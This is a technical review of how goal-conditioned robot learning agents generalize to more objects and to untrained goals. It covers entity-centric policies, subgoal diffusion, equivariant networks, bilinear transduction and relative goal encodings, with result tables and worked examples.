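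A function that accepts any number of objects may still fail to generalize to more objects than it was trained on. The same paper describes a function whose weighted sum includes only the two objects with the lowest values. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the objects, and it can match the ideal values perfectly for one or two objects, but it gives wrong values for three because it leaves one out.

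### From three cubes to six

The team trained an agent on images of three cubes, using the cubes' true positions only to calculate the reward, and tested it with one to six cubes. The table shows how often the agent completed the whole task and what share of the cubes reached their targets, both in percent.

| Cubes in the test | Whole task | Cubes on target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
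| 3 (training) | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 91.2 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 39.8 | 82.6 |

The average reward fell roughly linearly as the number of cubes grew, which the team relates to the theorem. The linear decline is weak support because the theorem only sets an upper limit on errors, which is compatible with many patterns of decline, and doesn't cover the test with six cubes.

Agents trained on more cubes lost less accuracy when one was added. For an agent trained on one cube, adding a second made the average distance between the worst-placed cube and its target about 15 times as large. For an agent trained on two, adding a third made it almost four times as large. For an agent trained on three, adding a fourth increased it by only half. Haramati and colleagues suggest that a single cube gives an agent no reason to learn how objects interfere with each other, and that three provide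 more practice at this than two. Similarly, the theorem covers no extra objects for M = 1 and only one for M = 2. The tower-building policy of 2019 also had the most trouble during training when a second block first appeared.

In a looser task, the 2024 agent sorted 12 cubes into three groups by color after training on three cubes. Each cube only had to end up near the goal position for its color, rather than at an exact position of its own.

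### Cloning with several possible orders

The Entity Interaction Transformer did much worse when it learned by behavioral cloning. Qi and colleagues found that it succeeded 89 percent of the time with one cube but only 14 percent with three. The cubes can be moved in any order, so the network may again be averaging movements toward different cubes.

EC-Diffuser keeps the particles but generates actions by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise can lead to different choices, so the policy can commit to one cube. It generates the particles' future positions along with the actions. It does not number the particles within an image, so reordering the input particles reorders the generated ones in the same way (permutation equivariance). EC-Diffuser succeeded 89 percent of the time with three cubes, compared with 53 percent for a version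 that generated only actions. This suggests that predicting where the objects will go helps the policy keep track of them.

After training on three cubes of varying colors, EC-Diffuser put 89 percent of the cubes on target with three cubes, 86 percent with four, 77 percent with five and 71 percent with six. A simpler diffusion policy that used the same particles fell from 39 percent with three to 12 percent with six. EC-Diffuser also learned to turn three T-shaped blocks to given angles. Adding a fourth block raised its average error from 0.82 radians (about 47 degrees) to 0.95, compared with about 1.57 for random behavior. The increase was small, but the error was already large with three blocks.

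### Generated subgoals

Value estimates also become less reliable on longer tasks with more objects. *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined a value-learning version of the Entity Interaction Transformer with a version of EC-Diffuser that generates subgoals instead of actions. The system was trained only on recordings of a scripted arm that picked up, placed or pushed one of three cubes at random.

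The subgoal generator learns from triples of states from the same recording. Given a state and a later one as the goal, it learns to produce the state up to 50 steps ahead. At test time, it proposes 256 candidates. The agent discards those its value function rates as too far away, then keeps the one that appears closest to the final goal. It pursues this subgoal for 25 steps and starts again. If no candidate looks closer to the goal than the current state, the agent receives the final goal.

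The table shows whole-task success in percent. "Exact" means the agent received exact positions. All three agents trained only on three cubes.

| Cubes in the test | With subgoals, exact | Without, exact | EC-Diffuser, exact | With subgoals, images | Without, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0 | 92.3 | 85.0 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| 3 (training) | 82.5 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 25.0 |
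| 4 | 65.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 49.0 | 19.3 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 25.7 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

Subgoals raised success for every number of cubes. The versions with and without subgoals share the same low-level policy and value function, so the gain comes from giving that policy different goals. When given exact positions, the agent with subgoals kept 31 percent of its three-cube success rate with six cubes, while the agent without them kept 20 percent. When given images, EC-Diffuser never scored above 4 percent, though it did well on the earlier pushing task, which had demonstrations of purposeful behavior.

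The generated subgoals helped partly because each one required only a small change. With three cubes on the table, a subgoal changed the position of 1.36 cubes on average. When the team replaced the diffusion model with a deterministic network, which gives only one answer for each input, its subgoals moved nearly all three cubes at once, and the success rate fell from 82.5 to 67.8 percent. Such a network averages the possible next states, and the arm may be unable to reach the result.

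In stacking, two agents with similar training scores generalized very differently to a fourth cube. With three cubes, the agent with subgoals scored 43.5 percent and EC-Diffuser scored 43.8 percent. With four, the agent with subgoals scored 28.8 percent and EC-Diffuser scored 1.5 percent. EC-Diffuser had done much better with two cubes, scoring 87.8 percent compared with 69.8 percent for the agent with subgoals. It also lost only two points when a fourth cube was added to the ordinary cube task, so it has no general weakness with four cubes. EC-Diffuser may have learned the particular sequences in the stacking recordings, which were more purposeful than the other recordings, but the team did not test this.

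Removing objects can cause failures too. In a task with blocks shaped like Tetris pieces, the agent with subgoals trained on three blocks. It then covered 61 percent of the target area with two or three blocks, 21 percent with seven, and 8 percent with one. The bound from 2024 excludes this case by assuming accurate values for every number of objects from one to M.

### More failures than compounding predicts

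Success would decline with six cubes even if the policy handled each cube as well as before, because more cubes give it more chances to fail. If the outcomes for the cubes are independent, 82.5 percent success on three cubes implies a success rate of 0.825^(1/3), or about 94 percent, for each cube. The expected rate for six cubes would then be 0.825², or 68 percent, but the agent with subgoals reached 25.7 percent.

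In the three-cube task, 88 percent of cubes ended up on target, not the 94 percent expected if failures were independent, so failures must have clustered in the same episodes. The numbers fit a simple account in which the arm deals with the cubes one after another, succeeds at each with a probability of 94 percent, and makes no further progress after its first failure. It would then complete 82.5 percent of the tasks and put 88 percent of the cubes on target, as the agent did. This account also predicts 68 percent success with six cubes, so clustering doesn't explain the shortfall.

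The results imply that the success rate per cube falls as cubes are added. It works out at 97 percent for one and two cubes, then 94, 90, 87 and 80 percent for three, four, five and six. The chance of failing on a given cube more than triples between three cubes and six. The agent from 2024 has the same problem. Its three-cube result fits independent outcomes almost exactly, and on that basis it should have completed 70 percent of the six-cube tasks, but it completed 40 percent.

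The decline per cube begins within the training range, with no sudden drop at the fourth cube. Part of the decline may therefore come from the task getting harder, but neither study trained an agent on six cubes for comparison. New colors did not contribute to the decline in the 2026 tests, because the three cubes in each training episode took their colors from the same six that appear in the larger scenes.

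### Crowding, time and attention

Six cubes leave less free space on the table than three, so the arm is more likely to bump a cube that is already in place. The 2024 study tested crowding separately from the number of cubes by moving the targets of three cubes next to each other. The success rate fell from 92 to 71 percent when the policy worked from images, but only from 98 to 96 percent when it received exact positions. Crowding can therefore hurt a policy that has to pick out cubes in images. It's less clear that crowding explains the fall from 82.5 to 25.7 percent, since that agent received exact positions. The 2024 test may understate the effect of crowding, though, because three neighboring cubes are a much easier scene than six and the arm only had to push the cubes, not lift them.

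Lack of time is a less likely cause. The 2026 tests allowed 1,000 steps for three cubes, 1,200 for four, 1,500 for five and 2,000 for six, so the time per cube was the same with six as with three. Three-cube episodes took 422 steps on average, counting failed attempts at the full limit. At twice that length, a six-cube episode would use less than half of its allowance. An arm that keeps repairing earlier work could still run out of time, as happened with the toppled towers in 2019. A test with longer limits would show whether time was the cause, but Haramati and colleagues report results for only one limit per number of cubes.

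Attention may also become less focused, because more objects share weights that always add up to 1. Suppose the cube that matters most for the next movement has a score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d that is 2 points higher than that of every other cube. With three cubes, it gets e²/(e² + 2), or 79 percent of the weight. With six, the same cube gets e²/(e² + 5), or 60 percent. The later layers would then receive a mixture unlike any from training. Image inputs add to this effect, because the team also raised the number of particles per view from 20 to 30 for the six-cube scenes.

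This explanation is still a conjecture. Li and colleagues plotted the attention weights in their tower-building policy and found that they were highest for the block about to be placed, but they used six blocks, a number the policy had trained on. One could test the explanation directly by measuring the weights as blocks are added, then artificially sharpening them to see whether the success rate recovers.

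## Symmetry as a way to reach untrained goals

A network can apply what it learns in one direction to other directions, much as a permutation-invariant network applies what it learns from one ordering of objects to any other. In the half-circle task, moving down to (0,−10) is the same as moving up to (0,10), rotated by 180 degrees. A network with rotational symmetry built in could learn both from upward trips alone.

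A symmetry group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse for every member, and the combined effect of any two members. The four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees form a group, and so do the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees.

A quarter turn counterclockwise sends (x,y) to (−y,x). Suppose the point is at (1,2) and its goal is at (1,8). The ideal rule, clip(g − s, −1, 1), gives the action (0,1), one step up. After a quarter turn the point is at (−2,1) and the goal at (−8,1), and the rule gives (−1,0), one step left. This is the old action after the same quarter turn. The trip takes six steps either way, so its value doesn't change. If ρ stands for the transformation, then

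π(ρs,ρg) = ρπ(s,g) and V(ρs,ρg) = V(s,g)

The policy is equivariant, because turning its input turns its output. The value function is invariant, because turning its input changes nothing.

In this task, each coordinate of an action must lie between -1 and 1, so the allowed actions form a square. Only quarter turns and reflections that map this square onto itself are safe. For example, the point may take the diagonal step (1,1), but turning that step by 45 degrees gives (0,1.41), which is over the limit.

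### When the best policy turns with the scene

Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, state two conditions for every transformation ρ in the group:

p(ρs′|ρs,ρa) = p(s′|s,a)

r(ρs,ρa,ρg) = r(s,a,g)

Here p is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The physics must work the same way in the turned scene, and a turned attempt at the turned goal must earn the same reward. It follows that

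Q*(ρs,ρa,ρg) = Q*(s,a,g)

where Q* is the optimal value of an action.

Having the goal as an input makes these conditions easier to meet. In *Equivariant Q Learning in Spatial Action Spaces*, Wang, Walters and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for agents without a goal input, but they had to assume that the scene's position and orientation don't affect the task. Pushing a block to one fixed corner violates that assumption, because turning the scene moves the block but not the corner. When the corner is an input, it turns with the block, and the sparse reward depends only on the distance between them, which rotation preserves.

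The proof by Tangri and colleagues combines state and goal into one larger state and applies an earlier theorem. A direct argument also works. Take any sequence of states and actions, and turn all of it. The turned sequence is just as likely as the original and earns the same reward, so the best return in the turned scene is at least as high as in the original. Turning back shows the reverse, so the two are equal. If a is the best action for s and g, then for any other action b

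Q*(ρs,ρa,ρg) = Q*(s,a,g) ≥ Q*(s,b,g) = Q*(ρs,ρb,ρg)

and ρa is the best action in the turned scene.

A policy could still break ties between equally good actions differently in different orientations. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, therefore claim only that at least one deterministic optimal policy is equivariant. Even this claim can fail if a transformation leaves the whole scene unchanged. For example, if a post stands exactly between a robot and its goal, the scene is its own mirror image, so a deterministic mirror-symmetric policy can't pick a side and heads for the post. A policy that picks a side at random avoids this.

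When the agent can't observe everything, Nguyen and colleagues add that its observations and initial beliefs must also have the symmetry. In one of their tasks, a robot faces two drawers that look alike, one of which is locked. If the north drawer were usually the unlocked one, it would make sense for the robot to try it first, but that habit would be wrong if the scene were rotated.

### Equivariant contrastive learning

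Tangri and colleagues built the eight rotations into a contrastive learner and called the result Equivariant Contrastive RL (ECRL). One encoder turns a state and action into a list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the critic scores how well the two lists match.

Each list consists of 64 blocks of eight numbers, one number per rotation. The layers share weights across directions, so turning the input by 45 degrees moves every number in a block along by one place. This makes the critic's score invariant to rotating the whole scene, as a smaller example with four quarter turns shows. If the state-action block is (3,1,0,2) and the goal block is (2,0,1,1), multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 6 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 8. A quarter turn of the whole scene shifts the blocks to (2,3,1,0) and (1,2,0,1), and the score is still 8. Turning only the goal gives 3 + 2 + 0 +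 2 = 7, so the score still depends on where the goal is.

A simpler way to get invariance is to keep only one number from each block, such as the largest. But that number stays the same when only the goal turns, so the critic loses information about the goal's direction, much like the distance-only encoding in the earlier example on a line. This version learned much less efficiently in tests by Tangri and colleagues.

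The actor, which chooses the movements, uses the same kind of layers. When the scene is rotated, its horizontal movements rotate with it, while its vertical movements and the gripper opening stay the same.

The team tested ECRL on simulated arms that reach, push and pick up objects. The agents received exact positions in seven tasks and camera images in four. ECRL generally learned faster than ordinary contrastive learning and reached higher final success rates. In one block-picking task no method learned from scratch, so the team added five demonstrations. The table shows success rates in percent for agents trained on fixed recordings.

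| Task | Recorded episodes | ECRL | Ordinary contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 5 | 90 | 57 |
| Reaching | 10 | 97 | 90 |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 10 | 36 | 28 |
| Pushing (Fetch arm) | 50 | 47 | 41 |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 10 | 60 | 45 |
| Pushing (Sawyer arm) | 50 | 73 | 68 |

The advantage shrinks as the data grow. It may also be a little flattering, because policies trained with ECRL produced the recordings.

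In SawyerBin, where the arm moves an object between bins, an ordinary contrastive learner that scored matches by distance did best when given exact positions. Tangri and colleagues suggest that the goals' positions vary too little for rotation to help.

All these tests drew goals from the same region as training, so they measured how fast and how well the agents learned, not whether they could reach untrained goals. An appendix reports tests that included untrained goals, using pushing and pick-and-place tasks. The training goals lay in one quadrant of the workspace, and the test goals came from all four. ECRL did better than ordinary contrastive learning and varied less between runs, but both did worse than when trained on the whole workspace.

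Quarter turns map the trained quadrant onto the other three, so an exact symmetry should have prevented much of that drop. The paper doesn't explain why it didn't. One possible reason is that the arm stands on one side of the table, so turning the scene changes how the arm has to bend. The test also isn't a clean measure of untrained goals, because about a quarter of the test goals lay in the trained quadrant and the learner could use any state it reached as a substitute goal, including states outside that quadrant.

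### Which goals a symmetry covers

A symmetry extends the training range only to start-goal pairs that its transformations can produce from trained ones. Suppose the point always starts at the center and its training goals lie on the upper semicircle of radius 10. A half turn about the center maps these goals onto the lower semicircle, so rotation extends the training range to the whole circle. Rotation can't extend it to goals at radius 20 because it doesn't change their distance from the center.

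Reflection across the horizontal axis also covers the lower semicircle, but reflection across the vertical axis adds no new goals because it maps the upper semicircle onto itself.

Translation shifts the start and the goal by the same amount. For example, shifting the trip from (0,0) to (0,10) up by 10 gives a trip from (0,10) to (0,20). The agent can therefore make familiar trips in new places, but their length and direction stay the same.

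| Test trip | Rotation about the center | Reflection across the horizontal axis | Translation | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (0,−10) | covered | covered | no | covered |
| (0,10) to (0,20) | no | no | covered | covered |
| (0,0) to (0,20) | no | no | no | no |

Doubling every coordinate would turn (0,10) into (0,20), but it would also turn a step of 1 into a step of 2, which the task forbids.

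With translation symmetry, the arm that practised short pushes in two strips of a table could also make those pushes in the middle. It could reach a crosswise target in the left strip too, because it has practised the same push on the right. It would then succeed on nearby goals everywhere, an ability that it lacked and that the doubling argument for distant goals requires. If the arm also had planning invariance, it could in principle push a block across the whole table, though neither property is enough alone. The target in the air would stay out of reach, because sliding or turning a scene on the table doesn't change any heights.

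### Walls, joint limits and gravity

Fixed obstacles break rotational symmetry because they don't rotate with the agent and its goal. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied the consequences on a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles. The agent's input contains its own position and the goal's, but not the obstacles' positions. Suppose a step works in three orientations but hits an obstacle in the fourth. An invariant critic has to give all four cases the same value, so at least some of those values are wrong. Temporal-difference learning then carries the error back to earlier states, including some far from any obstacle.

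The team bounds the error in a single update by

δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P

V_max is the highest possible value. ε_R is the difference between the true reward and its average over the group, and ε_P is the total variation distance between the true outcome distribution and its average over the group. The optimal values can be off by at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ. In the example, ε_P is 0.75 for the blocked step, because the average assigns a 75% chance of success to a move that never succeeds there. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 14,850, although no value can exceed 100. The bound is therefore useful for understanding how a local error spreads, but too loose for predicting how large the resulting errors will be.

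In the experiments, the strictly equivariant agent got worse much faster than the others as the number of obstacles increased. On a simulated UR5e arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, where contacts and joint limits break the symmetry, strictly equivariant agents became unstable or collapsed. On a simpler arm with a fixed gripper orientation, they did as well as the team's method.

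That method trains two predictors of the next state, one equivariant and one ordinary. A learned gate switches the agent to an ordinary policy where the two predictors disagree strongly. The gated agents were the most robust to obstacles, but the tests didn't hold out any region of goals. The gate also learns from visited states, so it may misjudge an obstacle in a part of the room the agent has never entered. The guarantee for untrained goals doesn't hold wherever the gate switches to the ordinary policy.

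Including the walls in the input would restore the symmetry, since they would rotate with everything else. But the agent would be learning about rotated copies of its room. If the untrained half of the real room has different walls, no rotation of the training data matches it.

Gravity limits which rotations can be treated as symmetries. Rotating a tabletop scene about the vertical axis doesn't change the direction of gravity relative to the scene, but tipping the scene on its side does. Chang and colleagues note that when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, their method mostly relies on its ordinary networks and gains little.

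### Tilted cameras and wrong symmetries

Rotating an image from a camera directly overhead is the same as rotating the objects, but rotating an image from a tilted camera produces one the camera could not record. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, call the symmetry in the tilted case extrinsic because it links real inputs to inputs that never occur. They call a symmetry incorrect if it links two real inputs that need different answers.

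Extrinsic symmetry usually helped. On five manipulation tasks with a tilted camera, the equivariant learner beat every ordinary learner in the comparison. Its performance declined as the camera angle dropped from 90 degrees (directly overhead) to 15, with much of the decline between 30 and 15.

Building in an incorrect symmetry hurt performance. In one test, a network received two pictures of three toy ducks and had to choose which of eight rotations separated them. The team reversed the sign of the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Turning both pictures together can swap the ducks' order and so change the correct answer, but an invariant network still gives the same answer. Reversing the sign makes no difference for rotations of 0 and 180 degrees, which are a quarter of the cases. In the rest, the network can be right at most half the time, so its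 accuracy can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 62.5 percent. The measured accuracy matched this limit, and an ordinary network did better. In a robot task where the team mirrored the images at random, the equivariant agent barely learned, while an ordinary one still found a useful policy.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) turned this ceiling into a general rule for classifiers. For example, if a symmetry built into a classifier links two inputs that need different answers, and those inputs occur 30 and 40 percent of the time, the classifier's error is at least 30 percent. The paper also found that extrinsic symmetry can be harmful, contrary to the encouraging 2022 results. Its theory assumes that test inputs come from the training distribution, so it doesn't measure the harm on untrained goals.

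The good results with tilted cameras don't show that an agent can reach untrained goals either. If an agent trains only on goals near the camera and then gets one at the far side of the table, the new picture isn't a rotated copy of any training picture, because distant objects look smaller. The built-in symmetry therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do. Left-right reflection can still hold when the camera is tilted. If the camera is centered, flipping the picture gives the same image as photographing the mirrored scene.

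### Built-in symmetry compared with rotated data

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training data and leaves the network unchanged. *Invariant Transform Experience Replay* (2019) added mirrored trajectories to the memory used for hindsight relabeling.

In an early test, *Goal-conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion*, Mavalankar (2020) collected data while simulated robots learned to walk in one direction, then tested them on goals in any direction. After ordinary training, the four-legged ant came within 2.16 units of its goal on average. Adding rotated copies of the data reduced this to 1.72, and also training the network to encode the original and rotated versions identically reduced it to 1.11. Mavalankar made the copies by turning the robot in the simulator and replaying its joint commands, which isn't possible when only fixed recordings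 are available.

On familiar goals, comparisons between equivariant networks and ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the data are mixed. In the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, the equivariant network did better at stacking blocks. At arranging bottles, it learned faster but ended at about the same level, because bottles are round and the task was already partly symmetric. In the duck test, training on rotated copies brought an ordinary network almost level with the equivariant one.

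The clearest comparison on untrained orientations comes from Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. Wang trained small world models on a restricted range of orientations, such as a quarter of the circle, and tested them on the rest. For an equivariant model, which has the symmetry built in, the error in the worst untrained orientation was 1.00 times the error in the trained range. For ordinary networks, the ratio was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three. Adding copies of the training data rotated through the whole group lowered it to between 1.06 and 1.46. When the models controlled a simulated task, the ratio was 1.000 for the equivariant model and 1.071 with rotated copies.

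The ratio of 1.00 follows from the design, because rotation preserves lengths and so the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes is the same size in every orientation. The more useful evidence is how badly ordinary networks did and how much of the difference rotated copies removed. Built-in symmetry also didn't make the predictions accurate. In three dimensions the error was about 0.43, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. In control, the planner must have the symmetry too, and a planner with a square limit on its actions keeps it only for quarter turns.

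Augmentation can also work where a built-in symmetry is awkward. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a robot's actions as paths of points on its gripper, drawn in the camera image. Rotating the image rotates the paths with it, even if the camera is tilted. The method averaged 75.2 percent on ten simulated tasks, compared with 63.1 and 53.6 percent for two versions of a policy with built-in rotation symmetry. The methods also differ in their cameras and action formats, so the improvement can't all be attributed to augmentation. The test also didn't hold out any range of poses. The rotated images all represent the same three-dimensional movement, so they make the policy more robust without adding new goals.

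*EquiVLA* (2026) adds the eight rotations to GR00T N1.5, a large robot model that follows written instructions. One test rotated the objects and the arm's hand by up to 25 degrees in either direction from the training layout and kept the camera fixed. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | No turn | Turned by +10 degrees | Average over 11 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.4 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
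| With an equivariant action network | 95.2 | 56.6 | 40.3 |
| With equivariant image processing as well | 98.0 | 54.4 | 43.7 |

At 10 degrees, the fully equivariant model kept 56 percent of its original success rate and the ordinary one kept 30 percent. The eight rotations are multiples of 45 degrees, so the design offers no guarantee at 10 degrees, even with a perfect overhead camera. The camera was also tilted. Beyond 15 degrees, all three models did badly.

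## Describing a new goal as a known goal plus a known difference

A built-in symmetry helps only if the designer knows in advance how the right action changes with the goal. Bilinear transduction, which Netanyahu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns this relation by comparing training examples. It describes an out-of-support goal as a training goal, called the anchor, plus a difference that also occurs between training goals.

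Suppose an agent trains on goals between 0 and 10 on a line and then receives the goal 15. An ordinary network would have to extrapolate. Bilinear transduction uses 10 as the anchor and gives the network the difference 5 and the anchor 10 as a pair. Training included each separately. For example, the goal 8 is the anchor 10 plus a difference of −2, and the goal 9 is the anchor 4 plus a difference of 5. Training never included the anchor 10 with the difference 5, because they add up to a goal outside the range.

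During training, the method draws two examples, x and x′, and the network learns to predict the answer for x from the difference Δx = x − x′ and the anchor x′. At test time, the method looks for an anchor that gives a familiar difference. For the goal 15, any anchor from 5 to 10 works, but 0 doesn't, because no two training goals are 15 apart. The prediction is

h(x) = f(Δx) · g(x′)

Here f and g are networks that each produce a list of p numbers. The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. An action with several parts, such as movement in three directions, has a separate pair of lists for each part.

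### Filling in a missing entry

An ordinary network can also fail on new combinations of known goals and known differences, so changing the input isn't enough. The product helps by limiting the possible answers. The table below uses made-up outputs for three training goals and leaves out the output for the goal 15.

| Difference | Anchor 4 | Anchor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | goal 2, output 2 | goal 8, output 4 |
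| +5 | goal 9, output 3 | goal 15, output ? |

If f and g each produce a single number, each output is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The table then has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other. The second row is 1.5 times the first, so the missing output must be 1.5 · 4 = 6. Mathematicians call this kind of problem matrix completion.

The rank of a larger table is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. If the correct output is the goal itself, as when a hand has to move to a given position, two products are enough. With f = (Δx, 1) and g = (1, x′), setting Δx = 5 and x′ = 10 gives 5 · 1 + 1 · 10 = 15.

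### Coverage, low rank and non-degeneracy

The method has a guarantee under three conditions. One is coverage, which means that the training data include the three known parts of the table, so that only the combination is new. When goals lie on a line, this limits the method to goals within one width of the training range on either side. For example, training goals between 0 and 10 never differ by more than 10, so the highest goal the method can describe is 20. In tests on one-dimensional functions, Netanyahu and colleagues found that predictions were accurate for about one width beyond the training data.

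The low-rank condition requires that a few products can express the correct outputs. Suppose a point at 0 can step left (−1) or right (+1), and its training goals lie between 1 and 10. The goal −5 is the anchor 2 plus the difference −7, both of which are familiar. But the correct action for every training goal is +1, and a rank-one table with three known entries of 1 must have 1 as its fourth entry, so the point moves right, away from its goal. The correct table has −1 as its fourth entry and has rank two.

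The choice of training pairs also affects the rank. When the task is to predict where to grasp mugs, bottles and teapots, pairing a mug with a teapot gives a more complicated relation than pairing two mugs. When Netanyahu and colleagues trained on all pairs, the average error on unfamiliar poses and sizes was 0.068. A learned weighting that favored suitable pairs lowered the error to 0.024.

Non-degeneracy requires the known entries to determine the whole pattern. If both entries in the first column were 0, the second row could be any multiple of the first, and the missing entry could be any number. Lists that are too long also leave the missing entry undetermined. With two numbers in each list, a model can match the outputs 2, 4 and 3 exactly and still give any value for the fourth. The theorem therefore requires the list length to equal the true rank, which a designer rarely knows. The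 exact length seems to matter less in practice, since Jung and colleagues found similar performance with lists of 32, 128 and 512 numbers.

Bilinear transduction did poorly on a polynomial of degree eight. Some of the products in the expansion of (x′ + Δx)⁸ may contribute too little to the output in the training range for the network to learn them. The expansion has only nine products, so its rank is probably not the obstacle.

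If all three conditions hold and the training error is small enough, the theorem gives

test error ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) · training error

Both errors are average squared errors. κ is larger when the training data cover the known parts of the table more thinly, M is the largest possible output, and σ measures how clearly the pattern appears in the known entries. Unlike the earlier bound for the half circle, this bound shrinks to zero with the training error, even when every test goal is out of support. But the multiplier is at least 9 · 65 = 585, because κ is at least 3 (the training data have to cover three parts of the table at once) and M is at least σ.

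### Tests on a simulated arm and hand

To apply the method to robots, Netanyahu and colleagues compared pairs of demonstrations at the same time step. They trained the network to predict the action in one demonstration from the state in the other and the difference between the two states. Each state includes the target position. For a new goal, the method picks one demonstration as the anchor and, at each time step, compares the robot's current state with the anchor's state at that step.

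A simulated arm trained on 1,000 demonstrations of reaching or pushing, with all targets on one side of the center line. The test targets were on the other side, up to 40 centimeters from the line for reaching and 30 for pushing. A simulated hand trained on 100 demonstrations of carrying a ball to a target whose horizontal coordinates were both between 0 and 30 centimeters. In testing, both were between −30 and 0. The table shows the average final distance from the target in centimeters.

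| Method | Reaching | Pushing | Carrying a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Linear model | 0.7 | 25.8 | 33.7 |
| Ordinary network | 3.6 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| DeepSets (adds separate encodings of state and goal) | 19.0 | 19.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary network given anchor and difference | 3.6 | 15.9 | 40.9 |
| Bilinear transduction | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14.7 |

Pushing is the clearest success. An ordinary network given the same anchor and difference missed by 15.9 centimeters, so most of the improvement comes from the product. Reaching is weaker evidence because a linear model did equally well. On the hand task, bilinear transduction still missed by about four times as much as the demonstrator. Its advantage there largely disappeared when the team added a layer of periodic functions to every network. It then missed by 36.5 centimeters, about as much as the other methods.

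In all three tasks, the test region was exactly as wide as the training region, so the tests stayed within the one-width limit and don't show how a robot behaves beyond it.

### Goals relative to the agent

A simpler approach is to subtract the agent's position s from the goal g and give the policy the difference g − s. The ideal rule for the half-circle task depends only on this difference. A policy that receives nothing else has translation symmetry, but it still has no training data for unfamiliar directions. From the center, the goal (0,−10) gives the difference (0,−10), which is as new to the policy as the goal itself.

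Relative goals can matter a lot when an agent doesn't know its own position. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) describes a simulated robot that navigates a room by camera. Giving the robot the goal's absolute position instead of its position relative to the robot lowered the success rate by 40 percent, as much as removing the goal. The robot probably couldn't relate a point on the map to what its camera showed.

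Near an obstacle, an agent needs to know its position as well as its difference from the goal. Suppose a wall crosses a room at x = 5. An agent at x = 4 with a goal at x = 6 has to go around the wall, while an agent at x = 7 with a goal at x = 9 can go straight ahead. The difference is 2 in both cases, so a policy that receives only g − s has to act the same way. Adding the agent's position to the input solves this, but the policy's behavior is then no longer guaranteed to carry over to new places.

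*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference in a learned space instead. The value network learns from trajectories, so its encoding can reflect routes around walls. The policy receives the direction and distance from the current position to the goal in this encoding. It also receives the full state, because a robot that has to push an object must act differently depending on which side of the object it is on.

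On its own, this change to the goal input raised success from 4 to 74 percent in the easiest of three pushing tasks. A policy of the same size with ordinary goal coordinates reached 5 percent. In a task where a four-legged robot first has to push a block out of its way, the same change lowered average success from 46 to 20 percent, though results varied widely between runs. The full method, which also practices on previously visited states, beat the ordinary method on seven of nine tasks. The agents trained separately on each task, so these scores show better learning but don't test transfer to an untrained region.

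*DAGR* (2026) points out a related weakness of a separate goal encoder. It gives a goal the same encoding wherever the agent is, so the encoding can't indicate what remains to be done. DAGR adjusts the goal encoding to the current state, guided by the difference between the two. This improved success on all but one of its navigation tasks with exact states. Removing the difference signal lowered success by less than four percentage points, so much of the benefit probably came from using the state at all.

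### Bilinear value networks

Products can also separate the parts of a value function. Hong, Yang and Agrawal (2022), in *Bilinear value networks*, write

Q(s,a,g) = f(s,a) · φ(s,g)

The list f(s,a) represents what an action does in the current state, and φ(s,g) represents where the agent should go from there. Suppose training has paired one action with goal A and another action with goal B, both from the same state. The network can then estimate the value of the first action for goal B, because it has already learned f for that action and φ for that goal.

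Schaul and colleagues' early value networks used φ(g), which doesn't depend on the state. In the room with the wall, φ(g) is the same list whichever side the agent is on, so f alone has to account for the detour. Including the state lets φ change along the route. Hong and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the inputs, such as giving the goal to both parts, and none worked as well.

In this design, φ still receives the new goal directly, so an out-of-support goal isn't turned into familiar parts. Hong and colleagues also tested how quickly agents adapt to new goals, not whether they succeed immediately. They trained agents on goals on the left or near the center, then continued training on goals on the right or farther out. The bilinear network adapted faster than an ordinary one. When they froze f and retrained only φ, the agent still did better than the ordinary network but stopped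 improving early, so what f had learned about actions depended partly on the training goals.

### Anchors in recent robot policies

Ordinary robot policies sometimes behave as if they use a known goal but ignore the difference. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) trained a robot to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations that left out a square in the middle of the workspace. When the cup was in that square or beyond the training area, the robot almost exactly repeated one of the demonstrated action sequences.

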